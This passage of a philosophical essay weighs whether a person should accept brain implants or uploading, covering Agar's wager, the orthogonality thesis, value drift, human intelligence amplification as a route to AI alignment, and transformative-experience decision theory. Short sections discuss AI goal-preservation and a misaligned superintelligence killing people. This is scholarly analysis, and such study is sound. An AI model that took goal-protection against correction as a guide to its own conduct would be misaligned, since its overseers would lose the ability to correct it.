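|---|---|---|
| Upload | A long, radically enhanced life | Death, with a machine in her place |
| Keep the brain | A long human life without the extra benefits | A long human life |

Agar thinks that by the time people can upload their minds, medicine will probably let them live long, healthy lives in their own bodies, as Kurzweil himself predicts. People who refuse to upload would then miss only some extra benefits, while uploading might kill them. Since nobody can rule out that risk, Agar concludes that uploading is irrational.

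A little algebra shows what he needs. Let *p* be the probability of failure, *U* the value of a successful upload and *B* the value of keeping the brain, and count death as zero. Uploading has the higher expected value only if

(1 − *p*)*U* > *B*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *B*/*U*.

If *B* is 100 and *U* is 110, she should accept the upgrade only if the risk of failure is below about 9 per cent. If *U* is 1,000, she should accept any risk below 90 per cent. So the possibility of failure is not enough to justify refusing, and Agar also has to show that a posthuman life would be only slightly better for her than a long human one. He thinks so because, in his view, human beings have little reason to value posthuman goods. Anyone who rejected his case for human limits can therefore reject the wager too.

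The acceptable risk also depends on what happens without the upgrade. If the engineer has a month to live, *B* might be 1 instead of 100, and with *U* at 110 she should accept any risk of failure below 99 per cent. Danaher, in IEET's *Can we upload our minds?*, would not bet on surviving an upload but says he would have nothing to lose if he were about to die anyway. But he might lose his last month, and his family might be left with an impostor. Schneider told Horgan that uploading would only create a doppelganger, but that she might take a chance on some brain chips if a brain tumour were about to kill her.

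Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose the dispute over identity, much as drug companies disclose medical risks. Customers could also see a counsellor first, as many patients do before genetic testing. The session could be short for the engineer's early implants, which leave her brain in place. If a surgeon can switch them off without harming her, the worst outcome is far milder than death. Agar's table starts to apply to her if she lets someone remove healthy tissue, or comes to depend on the machine to stay alive.

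## Whether intelligence can rise while values stay the same

The engineer could survive every operation and remain conscious, yet still lose what she most wanted to keep if the implants changed what she cares about. If surgeons could raise her intelligence without changing her terminal values, most of her dilemma would disappear, because she could think a thousand times better and still love the same people and want the same things. But if the brain's abilities and values depend on each other, any large gain in intelligence puts her values at risk, even with a careful surgeon and an honest manufacturer.

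### A claim about possible minds

The best-known argument that intelligence and values can vary independently is about AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which does not determine what the ends are. Final goals are roughly what other writers call terminal values. One of his examples is an extremely intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

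David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, which would support Bostrom's thesis. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a mind might plan brilliantly and still be unable to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at getting what he wants.

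Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He points out that brilliant scientists have had very different morals, from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to the vindictive Isaac Newton. He then argues that anyone who rejects the thesis has to believe that there is some goal no highly capable mind could pursue, even if a whole society spent a million years and enormous resources trying to build a mind that did. That is hard to accept, so the thesis is probably true of possible minds.

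According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind could exist with almost any combination of intelligence and values. But the engineer needs a way to make her own brain far more intelligent without changing her values. The mind she wants could exist even if every way of getting there from her present brain would change them. Armstrong acknowledges this limit and does not try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense".

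He also leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent. This exception matters little for AI, but people have many such goals. The engineer may want to be her husband's intellectual equal, or to solve problems by her own unaided effort. She could perhaps keep these wishes after a huge gain in intelligence, but she couldn't satisfy them. They resemble the attachments that Agar defends, so the thesis is least helpful to the people most worried about enhancement.

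Bostrom is cautious about enhancing a human mind. He thinks an upload might inherit the motives of the person it copied and keep some of them as it became superintelligent, but he warns that its values could easily become corrupted. He does give one reason for optimism. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to protect them, and a more intelligent agent would presumably be better at protecting them.

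However, Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. Also, if the third implant slightly shifts the engineer's values, she will wake up more intelligent and with good reason to protect her new values rather than the old ones.

### Whether values are a separate part of the mind

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor doubts that minds divide neatly into separate parts for beliefs and values. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* she rejects both the idea that all minds come to share the same goals as they grow more intelligent and a strong form of orthogonality, on which better thinking leaves values unchanged. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* agrees with her, and argues that values are partly tied to a mind's language, its picture of itself and the concepts it uses to describe the world. When thinking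 improves, these change, and some values change with them.

Suppose the engineer has always wanted to leave wild rivers in their natural state. After a few implants she understands ecology far better, and realises that people have been altering every river she knows for thousands of years. She has to work out whether she cared about the absence of human influence, the fish, or the look of the place. Her old value doesn't settle this, because she never had to tell them apart. Bostrom distinguishes a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about what those values are, but it is hard to say which has happened to her.

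Taylor gives a different kind of example in the discussion of *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*. Programmers who want an AI agent to beat the game Minecraft do much better if they reward it for exploring and collecting resources as well as for winning. Rewarding only winning fails in practice, but with the extra rewards the agent also values things other than winning. How capable this kind of learner becomes depends on what it values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly claims that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

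These arguments are mostly about how a mind acquires its abilities. They don't show that adding something to an adult brain must change its values, and using a pocket calculator evidently doesn't change a person's values. But they do give reason to doubt that the engineer's values would stay the same if an implant controlled what she notices or finds interesting. If her curiosity and her concern for others helped to build her intelligence, they are probably still involved in how it works, and a surgeon could not easily increase her intelligence without changing them too.

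### "Growing Up is Hard"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued for entanglement in his 2009 essay "Growing Up is Hard". Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. Enlarging one region would therefore make every other region work in conditions that evolution never tested.

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with it are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of adult strangers. They often talk early and well, though some never learn basic arithmetic. Yudkowsky follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who noted that the back of the cortex is smaller than normal in these people while the frontal lobes are largely spared. Signals from the frontal regions, including some social emotions, may therefore have more influence than signals from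 other regions. If Deacon is right, changing the relative size of brain regions changes what a person wants as well as what they can do.

Yudkowsky's other evidence is psychosis. An imbalance in brain chemistry so subtle that researchers still argue about what it is can leave a healthy student convinced that everyone is conspiring against them. He also thinks the danger grows as changes accumulate, because each one takes the brain further outside the range it can tolerate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of ten changes has a 2 per cent chance of doing serious damage. Someone then has an 82 per cent chance of getting through all ten. If the risk instead starts at 2 per cent and rises by two percentage points with each change, the chance is only 31 per cent.

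Yudkowsky described unassisted enhancement as a "desperate race against madness". He also feared that goals could shift too gradually for the person to notice, whereas madness would be easier to spot. But he wasn't opposed to enhancement, and he thought a sufficiently trustworthy AI might understand the brain well enough to adjust everything that depended on a given change.

The essay probably makes brains sound more fragile than they are. People recover surprisingly well from some strokes, and a brain that had time to adapt might tolerate a series of small enhancements. Speeding up every part of the brain by the same factor would avoid upsetting the balance between regions. But it might still cause problems, because the brain learns partly by linking events that occur within a certain interval of each other, and the outside world would not speed up with it.

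Yudkowsky's worry about which signals dominate applies to the engineer even though her implants leave her brain tissue in place. If an implant always responded before her own brain did, its signals would often dominate, and the slower brain regions would get less practice. Her sense of what a friend is feeling might fade as a result, even though nobody had altered it directly.

### Why evolution has not done it already

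Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn this kind of worry into a practical test. When someone proposes an enhancement, they ask why, if it is so good, human beings have not already evolved that way. Failing to find an answer is a warning that the enhancement may have a hidden cost. They accept three kinds of answer:

- Changed trade-offs. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. A busier brain would have been a serious burden for ancestors who often went hungry, but most people in rich countries can easily afford the calories.
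- Evolutionary restrictions. Some useful things are beyond the reach of natural selection. Living cells can't make titanium skeletons, and they could probably never have made silicon chips to help neurons compute.
- Value discordance. Evolution favours whatever spreads genes, and people want other things. Nobody needs to wonder why humans did not evolve an off-switch for fertility, but many people are glad to have contraceptives.

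The second answer seems to justify the engineer's implants simply because they contain silicon chips. But *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) points out that if evolution could have produced the same effect by other means, the chip's novelty doesn't explain why it never did. For the arithmetic implant, there is another good explanation, which is that hunter-gatherers seldom needed to count beyond ten. An implant that made the engineer more detached in negotiations is more suspicious. Brain chemistry could easily have made people more detached, so greater detachment presumably had some disadvantage, and she should find out what it was before getting the implant.

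Value discordance also requires care. Suppose a pill improves memory, and the only available explanation for why people didn't evolve better memory is that it somehow reduced reproduction. The buyer still needs to know how. Bostrom and colleagues mention the "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories but which were also more sensitive to pain. A person might accept that side effect, but would want to know about it first.

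Critics say the test assumes that evolution gets nearly everything right. Bostrom and his colleagues answer that if they overrate evolution, the test will flag too many enhancements as risky, which makes any enhancement that passes more credible. This is a fair defence of the test as a guide to safety, but the test is much less useful for judging whether values survive. One of their examples is a drug that makes people more compassionate. More compassion may have been bad for our ancestors, who needed to threaten their enemies convincingly, but it would be good for society now. The drug therefore passes the test, even though its purpose is to change what people care about.

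### Trade-offs in the laboratory

In "Why Aren't We Smarter Already?" (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig reviewed the evidence for such costs and found two patterns in earlier experiments. First, a drug such as a stimulant improves attention up to a point and then makes it worse, so people who already concentrate well may gain nothing or even do worse. Second, improving one ability can harm another. Hills and Hertwig conclude that the mind balances competing demands and that more of any one thing is not always better.

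"The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement" (Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh, 2013) gives a clear example of the second pattern. About 20 healthy adults spent six days learning made-up symbols that stood for numbers. One group received a weak electric current through the scalp over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, another received it over the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and a third received a sham treatment. The researchers measured how quickly people learned the symbols and how automatic their knowledge became. To test how automatic it was, they asked which of two symbols was physically larger. Someone who reads numbers automatically is slower to answer when the physically larger symbol stands for the smaller number.

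In one experiment, electrical stimulation of the parietal cortex through the scalp made people learn faster but left their knowledge less automatic, while prefrontal stimulation had the opposite effects. The groups were small, so the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable, and stimulation through the scalp is crude compared with an implant. The experiment does show that testing only the ability an enhancement targets can miss a loss in another. It has no direct bearing on values, because both the gain and the loss were in cognition.

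Implants that treat psychiatric illness are more relevant to the question because they act on circuits for emotion and motivation. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who had received deep brain stimulation for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Many described changes beyond their symptoms, such as being more confident or more direct with other people. Some said they had become more themselves. This is hard to interpret, as de Haan and her colleagues acknowledge, because the disorder had shaped these people's lives for years and they had no healthy earlier self for comparison.

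Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) reported on a man from the Netherlands who had never cared much about music until he received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, when he developed a passion for Johnny Cash. He lost interest whenever the stimulator was off. One case proves little, and a taste in music is not a moral commitment. Still, the stimulation appears to have changed what he enjoyed for its own sake without making him any more intelligent.

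The closest thing so far to the engineer's advisory implants is a device that warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely. It recorded brain activity and showed the level of risk on a handheld unit, but did not stimulate the brain. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people who had used it. One felt that the device had become part of her and gave her a confidence she had lacked. Another felt less in control and became depressed. The implant only gave them information, so a person may feel differently about herself even if a device leaves her brain's circuits alone. These were changes in narrative identity, however, and the interviews do not show that anyone's terminal values had changed.

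Gilbert has also warned against making too much of such reports. With John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen, he searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation changes personality, identity or the self. They found many philosophical papers discussing such changes, often relying on the same few cases, but very few first-hand studies of them. They still think the changes might be real and serious, and they want researchers to develop better ways of measuring them.

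More recent implant research has mostly aimed at reading the brain. In a 2025 study, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded words that four people with severe paralysis were only imagining saying. They measured decoding accuracy and had no particular reason to ask whether the participants still cared about the same things. None of these studies tests radical enhancement. The patients did not become more intelligent than other people, and the healthy volunteers became only slightly better at learning about nine symbols. The evidence makes it plausible that implants can shift motives and that cognitive gains have drawbacks, but it is not enough to estimate how likely the engineer's seventh implant is to change her values. No one yet has the measure of values needed to enforce a rule like Roger Dearnaley's, which permits cyborg changes only if they leave values intact.

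### What people refuse to change

People seem much more willing to enhance some of their traits than others. In four studies, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin (2008) asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve various abilities. Respondents were fairly open to drugs for memory and wakefulness but reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Only about one in ten would take a pill to become kinder, even though a compassion drug easily passes the evolutionary test.

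This reluctance disappeared when an advertisement presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really were, instead of as enhancing them. They then became as willing to improve fundamental traits as any others. A company selling the engineer her later implants would presumably advertise them the same way. The studies were also about imaginary pills, and people who refuse them in a questionnaire may feel differently once their colleagues are taking them.

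In "The Essential Moral Self" (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people how much various mental changes, such as those caused by a brain injury or a pill, would alter someone's identity. Respondents thought moral changes affected identity more than changes in memory, perception or ordinary preferences. A year later, the two researchers surveyed 248 people whose relatives had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or the motor neurone disease ALS. Moral changes did the most to make a relative seem like a stranger, and memory loss by itself had hardly any effect.

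The dementia study is more persuasive than the invented cases because the families had watched real people change. If they are right, the engineer could lose most of her memories to an implant and her husband would still recognise her as herself, but she would become a stranger to him if she lost her honesty or kindness. Theories that make survival depend on memory imply nearly the opposite. But Strohminger and Nichols were studying how people judge identity, and those judgements may partly express disapproval. Kevin Tobia (2015) found that people were more likely to say a man had become someone else when he turned cruel than when he turned kind. So an implant that made the engineer a better person might change her values as much as one that made her worse, and attract far less attention.

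### Making people clever enough to align AI

Some people who worry about AI think nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, which means getting it to reliably want what people would want it to. They propose delaying such AI for as long as possible and meanwhile creating much more intelligent humans, who might solve the problem. Yudkowsky now supports this plan, although in 2009 he was annoyed by people who suggested augmenting humans as an easy alternative to building AI. He has since become far more pessimistic about aligning AI, so he may now be more willing to risk augmented humans going mad before they solve the problem.

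tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives a fuller defence. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for the risk of human extinction or something equally final.) Good outcomes are narrow targets, since there are many more ways to harm a patient with a knife than to cure one. If a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, people also can't learn by trial and error, and must get it right in advance by thinking. More brainpower should therefore help with making AI safe more than it helps with making it dangerous. tsvibt also applies the reversal test, and doubts that the present level of intelligence happens to be the safest.

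An obvious worry is that many of the new geniuses would build dangerous AI. tsvibt concedes that some might, but expects that smarter researchers would see the danger more easily, and that warnings from people who were plainly cleverer and better informed would be harder to dismiss. Another critic might say that the world needs better values and more wisdom, not more cleverness. tsvibt replies that wisdom is itself a difficult cognitive task and that "even values depend on understanding". If so, people who understand vastly more will probably come to have different values, and the plan to create them relies on those values being better. tsvibt leaves value drift to an earlier post, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which discusses it briefly while arguing for putting more money and talent into creating such people.

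Sceptics on forums where people discuss the plan argue that anyone who distrusts a superintelligent machine because nobody can fully analyse it should also distrust a human with an IQ of 300 and ordinary drives for status. They add that if it is reasonable to assume a decent person will stay decent as their intelligence grows, perhaps one could assume the same of a well-behaved AI, in which case alignment would be much easier than the plan's supporters believe. Supporters reply that a chatbot may produce kind words through a process unrelated to kindness, whereas many humans really do care about other people. That is a good reason to prefer a human starting point, but it doesn't show how much of the caring would survive a radical change to the brain.

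*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* tries to fill this gap by arguing that people have some access to their own minds and can notice when their values are shifting. Implants that improved introspection as well as intelligence should therefore make their values more stable. The post suggests that the artificial parts repeatedly translate their activity back into the kind of signals a brain uses, so that people could introspect on those parts too. Organisers would choose candidates with long records of helping others, interview their friends and relatives, and enhance several people together so that no one person could go astray alone.

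The post acknowledges that knowing what one values does not bring control over it. People with depression, for example, often want to enjoy what they used to enjoy and can't. Direct access to the brain might help them, but it could also make things worse. The post cites a woman with an electrode in her thalamus who pressed a button for pleasure so often that she neglected everything else. A person in that state is too incapacitated to do much damage, so the post treats changes that would leave someone fully capable, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders, as more worrying. It also questions whether people can observe their own motives well enough, since psychologists have known for decades that people often give confident but mistaken explanations of their own choices.

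A commenter on the post argues that kindness alone would not be enough. A vastly more intelligent person might start with ordinary kindness and conclude that the resources keeping existing people alive would do more good supporting new and happier beings. The commenter would rather choose people who have kept promises at a personal sacrifice, with nothing to gain, and who would be bound by a specific commitment to the humans already alive. The original poster agrees that commitment matters and admits having no principled way to select for it, but doubts that a truly kind being would kill people to reuse their atoms.

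The reply also recommends changing small parts one at a time and keeping an earlier version of the person to inspect the result and undo it if necessary. An upload could do this by keeping a copy. The engineer could try something similar by switching off her implants every month and checking whether she still approved. But her brain would have adapted to the implants during the month, so she would not quite be the earlier version, and without them she might not understand the decisions she was supposed to judge.

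How much this matters depends on how intelligent the researchers would have to be. If people slightly beyond today's best scientists could solve alignment, organisers could draw on plenty of experience with similar people. They would still have to choose carefully, because brilliant people differ greatly in character, as Armstrong observes. If the problem requires minds far outside the human range, the researchers would first have to keep their values through a rapid and poorly understood increase in intelligence, which is much the same problem they were supposed to solve for AI.

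## Whether anyone can rationally choose to become a different kind of being

Suppose the engineer accepts that the later implants will change her values. The usual way to decide whether to have them is to compare life with and without them and choose the one she values more. But she doesn't know what the upgraded life is like, and the woman living it may value different things. She and her upgraded self could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the operation was a good idea.

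### Vampires and durian

The philosopher L. A. Paul compares such choices to an offer from Dracula. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, a person has one chance to become a vampire, and all their friends have already taken it. The friends drink the blood of cows and chickens, love their new lives and would never go back, but they can't explain the appeal to a human. Their enthusiasm is hard to rely on because they now have the preferences of vampires.

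In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches them what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or how they define the kind of person they are. Paul calls an experience transformative only if it is both, as she thinks having a first child can be.

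Either change can happen without the other. Someone who tastes durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, learns what it tastes like but remains much the same person. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes the opposite case. Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation, and she expects police work to make her value conformity more. She can easily imagine this because she already values conformity, but she doesn't know whether to decide by her current values or the ones she would have later.

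The two changes cause different problems for expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. The theory tells people to choose the action A with the highest

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × U(A, s),

where P(s) is the probability of each way things could turn out and U is how much the chooser values the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team that has an even chance of winning, with a profit of $105 if it does. The expected value is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50, so the bet is worth taking. The bettor doesn't know who will win, but does know what the money is worth. If an implant is epistemically transformative, the engineer doesn't know what the upgraded life would be worth to her, so she has no number for U. If it is personally transformative, she has a different U for each self, and the theory doesn't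 tell her which to use.

Brain implants may be epistemically transformative in this way. For *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* (2024), Tubig and Klein interviewed people at risk of dementia who had a close relative with the condition. The participants watched short videos about imaginary implants, including one that would let its user remember long grocery lists. They could usually discuss the ethics, but some struggled to imagine being enhanced themselves. One would have welcomed regaining the abilities they had at 20, but said of anything higher, "I have no idea what that would be like."

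Tubig and Klein acknowledge that the videos may have lacked detail. Everyone knows what remembering is like, so a slightly better memory is probably not hard to imagine. The engineer's second implant, which drafts her designs, is much stranger. The philosopher Amy Kind thinks people can imagine unfamiliar experiences by building on familiar ones, as when someone uses babysitting to imagine parenthood, and that this gets gradually harder as the experiences become less familiar. If she is right, the engineer can judge her first implant fairly well but can hardly judge her tenth.

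People can sometimes choose sensibly without knowing what something is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into but nobody can describe. It seems rational to look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's ratings isn't choosing by what the experience would be like for her, which is how people want to make deeply personal decisions. That may be a loss, but an impersonal choice can still be rational. The box is a poor guide to implants, though, because looking inside doesn't change what people enjoy, while an implant could satisfy its users by changing what satisfies them.

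### Gandhi's pill

In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people.

1. Gandhi expects that if he takes the pill, he will want to kill people and will probably do so.
2. By his present values, those deaths would be terrible.
3. His later self would approve of them, but Gandhi is deciding now, and that approval makes the deaths no less terrible to him.
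4. So he refuses.

Bostrom's point that an agent has a reason to protect its goals rests on the same reasoning. It implies that the engineer should refuse an implant that would make her indifferent to her friends, even if she would be delighted afterwards, but can accept one that only makes her better at helping them.

The argument does allow some changes of values, because a small change might serve a person's present values well. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. Gandhi could give the money to charity and would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, so he accepts. But when he considers the next pill, he is already slightly less reluctant to kill, and after enough pills he is a murderer. A series of implants could change the engineer's values in the same way, so she might want to fix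 a stopping point before she starts.

Human beings don't fit the argument as neatly as a machine with one goal, because they sometimes want better values than they have. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. Giang also wishes he were a little less like this, and expects that spending time with his friend Gail would loosen him up. He can judge by his present values, as Gandhi does, and still choose to change, because those values include a view about what he ought to value. The argument therefore rules out only the changes that a person would reject on reflection, and people often don't know which those are. (Extrapolated volition, the idea of working out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, is partly an attempt to find out.)

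The online post *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* mentions people with pollen allergies, who care a great deal about pollen but would gladly take a drug that stopped them caring. They mind pollen only because it makes them ill, so they are no real exception. The post raises the question of whether willingness to give up a concern is a good guide to whether it matters morally. Such willingness is a guide to what someone values for its own sake, but only a rough one, because Giang really does value seriousness and would still give some of it up.

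### Averaging two selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a plain summary of his book, Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them, and should give some weight to the selves who will live with the results, and perhaps to the past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. He came to the subject after struggling for years to decide whether to adopt a child.

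He takes a weighted average of the selves' utilities and then calculates expected utility as usual. The following numbers are invented.

| | Staying | Upgrading |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 10 | 4 |
| Upgraded self | 2 | 30 |
| Average with equal weights | 6 | 17 |

If the present self has weight *w* and the upgraded self has the rest, upgrading wins when

4*w* + 30(1 − *w*) > 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*),

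which simplifies to *w* < 28/34, or about 0.82. The engineer would have to give her present self more than four-fifths of the weight to justify staying as she is. Pettigrew says that duties to other selves limit the weights without fixing them, so two reasonable people with these ratings could choose differently. One option is to weight a later self by Parfit's psychological connectedness. Upgrading would then win if the later self kept 48 per cent of the links and lose if it kept 12 per cent.

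The engineer doesn't know that her upgraded self would rate the new life at 30. Pettigrew treats this like any other uncertainty, and would have her use evidence about how other people reacted. If nine in ten recipients rate the upgraded life at 30 and one in ten at −60, its expected rating is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 60 = 21, and upgrading is the better choice only if *w* is below 0.76. But the philosopher Sarah Moss points out that such a figure is no use to someone who may belong to an exceptional group. The first people to accept a tenth implant would probably be enthusiasts, and the engineer might not react as they did.

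A more basic problem is that the two selves' utilities may not be on the same scale. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, explains the standard way of measuring utilities, which Pettigrew uses. The best outcome gets 10 and the worst gets 0. If someone is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 7.5. The choice of 10 is arbitrary, because if the best outcome got 100, the third would get 75 and the person would make exactly the same choices.

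So it is equally legitimate to divide all the upgraded self's numbers by ten, making them 0.2 for staying and 3 for upgrading. With equal weights, staying now averages 5.1 and upgrading 3.5, so the advice reverses even though neither self has changed her mind. Upgrading now has the higher weighted average only if *w* is below about 0.32.

One simple remedy is to score each self's worst option 0 and her best option 1. Upgrading then scores higher overall whenever the present self has less than half the weight. But this counts a mild preference as much as a desperate one. Pettigrew instead tries to match intervals on the two scales. For example, if both selves cared equally about curing a friend's illness, the value they place on the cure could serve as a common unit. The engineer would need to know that they did, though, and an implant might have changed how much she cares. Paul also objects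 that Pettigrew treats a future self like another person, when the engineer wants to know whether the upgraded life would be good for her.

These objections don't justify ignoring the later self. Anyone who gives future preferences any weight has to compare them with present ones, and people make rough comparisons like this when they save for retirement. Such a comparison is probably good enough for the first implant or two, because the engineer would still have much the same concerns afterward, but it becomes far less reliable for a mind that has invented new concerns.

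Averaging can also rule out something both parties want. Pettigrew imagines two friends, Maura and Noni, deciding whether to see a film that is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura would rate a biopic at 3 and a drama at −5, and is 75 per cent confident that the film is a biopic. Noni's ratings are the reverse, and she is 75 per cent confident that it is a drama. Each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, which is better than 0 for staying at home. But the average of their ratings is −1 whichever film it is. Two selves could likewise favour an implant for opposite reasons, and averaging their preferences would rule it out. Pettigrew thinks people who agree for opposite reasons agree only superficially, so he doesn't consider this objection decisive.

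Randell's own objection is that the standard method measures how much someone values an outcome that is certain to happen, which may differ from how much they value it when it is uncertain. A mountaineer may value climbing Everest partly because she might fail, so a guaranteed ascent would be a different experience. The objection applies only to people who value the risk itself, who may include some early cyborgs.

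The philosopher Krister Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, proposes instead judging each life by how the person would feel about it while leading it. The engineer would then compare the 10 she now gives staying human with the 30 she would give upgrading once upgraded, and ignore the other two ratings. She would still need a common scale, since dividing the 30 by ten would reverse the answer here too. The rule also gives no weight to her present horror at what she might become. It covers only prudence, so Gandhi could still refuse his pill on moral grounds.

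### A good that no human could choose

Averaging assumes that the upgraded life is a coherent option for her. Martha Nussbaum questions this in "Transcending Humanity" (1990), which discusses Odysseus's refusal of an immortal life with the goddess Calypso. Much of what humans admire depends on human limits. Courage, for example, requires having something to lose, so an immortal who can't be hurt has little use for it. To choose a life, a person has to see it as good by standards she already has. If a nonhuman life has no place for what she admires, she has no basis for choosing it. On Agar's anthropocentric ideal, posthuman goods are worth less to a human being. Nussbaum goes further and doubts that a human could coherently aim at them.

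Blake, in *Technological Transcendence*, applies this argument to cyborgs, by which he means people with any mechanical parts integrated into their bodies. He doubts that a prosthetic leg would change anyone's nature, but thinks a more thorough change might. A courageous, loyal and strong person could become a being for whom these traits are not virtues, and it is unclear what that life could mean to her beforehand.

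Blake's answer comes from Richard Volkman, who argues that trying to exceed our limits, even to the point of becoming godlike, is part of human nature. A human being can therefore have a human reason to become something else. Blake also suggests that becoming cyborgs is inevitable, but that doesn't follow, since people fail to do many things they want to do. The wish to exceed limits gives the engineer a reason to leave her present condition, but it is too general to help her much in choosing which of many possible minds to become.

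Nussbaum's argument is more convincing about immortality than about intelligence. A far more intelligent engineer could still die, lose people she loves and keep promises against her own interests, so she would still have a use for courage and loyalty. The argument applies to her mainly if the later implants make her invulnerable, or give her aims she can't now recognise as worth having.

Agnes Callard's account of aspiration offers a reply even then. People often pursue a good before they understand it. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste, but suspects there is something to appreciate. Callard calls a provisional reason like this "proleptic" and thinks it is rational to act on it. The learner understands the value better with practice, so she doesn't have to judge the result at the start. Callard thinks even parenthood is less of a leap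 than Paul suggests, because prospective parents often spend a long time thinking and learning about it.

This is a good description of someone who studies physics for years and wants an implant to help her go further. It fits less well when the implant itself changes her. A novice who tastes a hundred wines without enjoying any can conclude that wine is not for her. If a surgeon installed a love of wine, she would love it whether or not it was worth loving. Wine drinkers can also learn from connoisseurs, but the first posthumans would have no earlier posthumans to learn from.

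Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. According to Bykvist's (2015) review of her book, *Transformative Experience*, she holds that the choice is rational if someone values finding out what the new life is like, whether it turns out good or bad. An explorer might sincerely give this reason for getting an implant. But this desire is an odd reason to risk a marriage, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two upgrades, since both would reveal something.

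### Trying it first

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose 2006 paper "Big Decisions" anticipated much of this debate, doubted that people can rationally make choices that would transform who they are. She thought they could still act reasonably by making the change more gradual and keeping a way out, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Someone considering an implant could ask for smaller ones, or rent one for a month.

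After a month's trial she would know what the implant is like, which removes much of the epistemic problem. The trial helps less with changed values, because she still has to decide which self should judge the trial. Her upgraded self is the judge if she decides with the implant running, but if she switches it off first, she has to rely on memory. The psychologist Linda Levine found that the more people's opinion of a politician had changed, the less accurately they recalled their earlier feelings about him. Paul adds that an experience can be irreversible even when the action can be reversed. A month of understanding things no other human can follow might make ordinary conversation seem dull for years afterward.

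Taking smaller steps has a similar limitation, because people can assess each step without being able to assess where the steps will lead. Having coffee with a new acquaintance is an easy decision, and so is dinner after that, but decades later the couple may have become people neither could have imagined. The result may be a happy marriage, but people can also join cults this way.

The option to reverse an upgrade is useful only if the upgraded person might take it, and she may well not want to. To her, the reversal would look like Gandhi's pill. Her refusal would therefore be weak evidence that the upgrade was good, as a pod person's would be. Suppose that 95 per cent of people refuse to go back after a good upgrade, and 90 per cent refuse after a bad one that has changed their values to suit it. A refusal is almost equally likely in both cases, but a request to go back is twice as likely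 after a bad upgrade (10 per cent against 5). People considering the implant should therefore give more weight to a request to remove it than to a refusal.

Even when a person's judgement is sound, being glad of a choice afterwards can mislead them about whether it was right. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. Waiting three months would avoid that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and be glad not to have had a different one, but she still ought to wait.

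The engineer could also try to bind her later self. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and asks his wife to regard him as dead if he ever loses his ideals. The engineer might authorise her husband to switch off the implants if she stops caring about the people she now loves. The upgraded woman could object that her earlier self, a less informed stranger, was running her life, much as one might object to holding a person with dementia to instructions they wrote years earlier. Her objection would be a good one if she had become wiser rather than merely colder, but her husband might be unable to tell which had happened.

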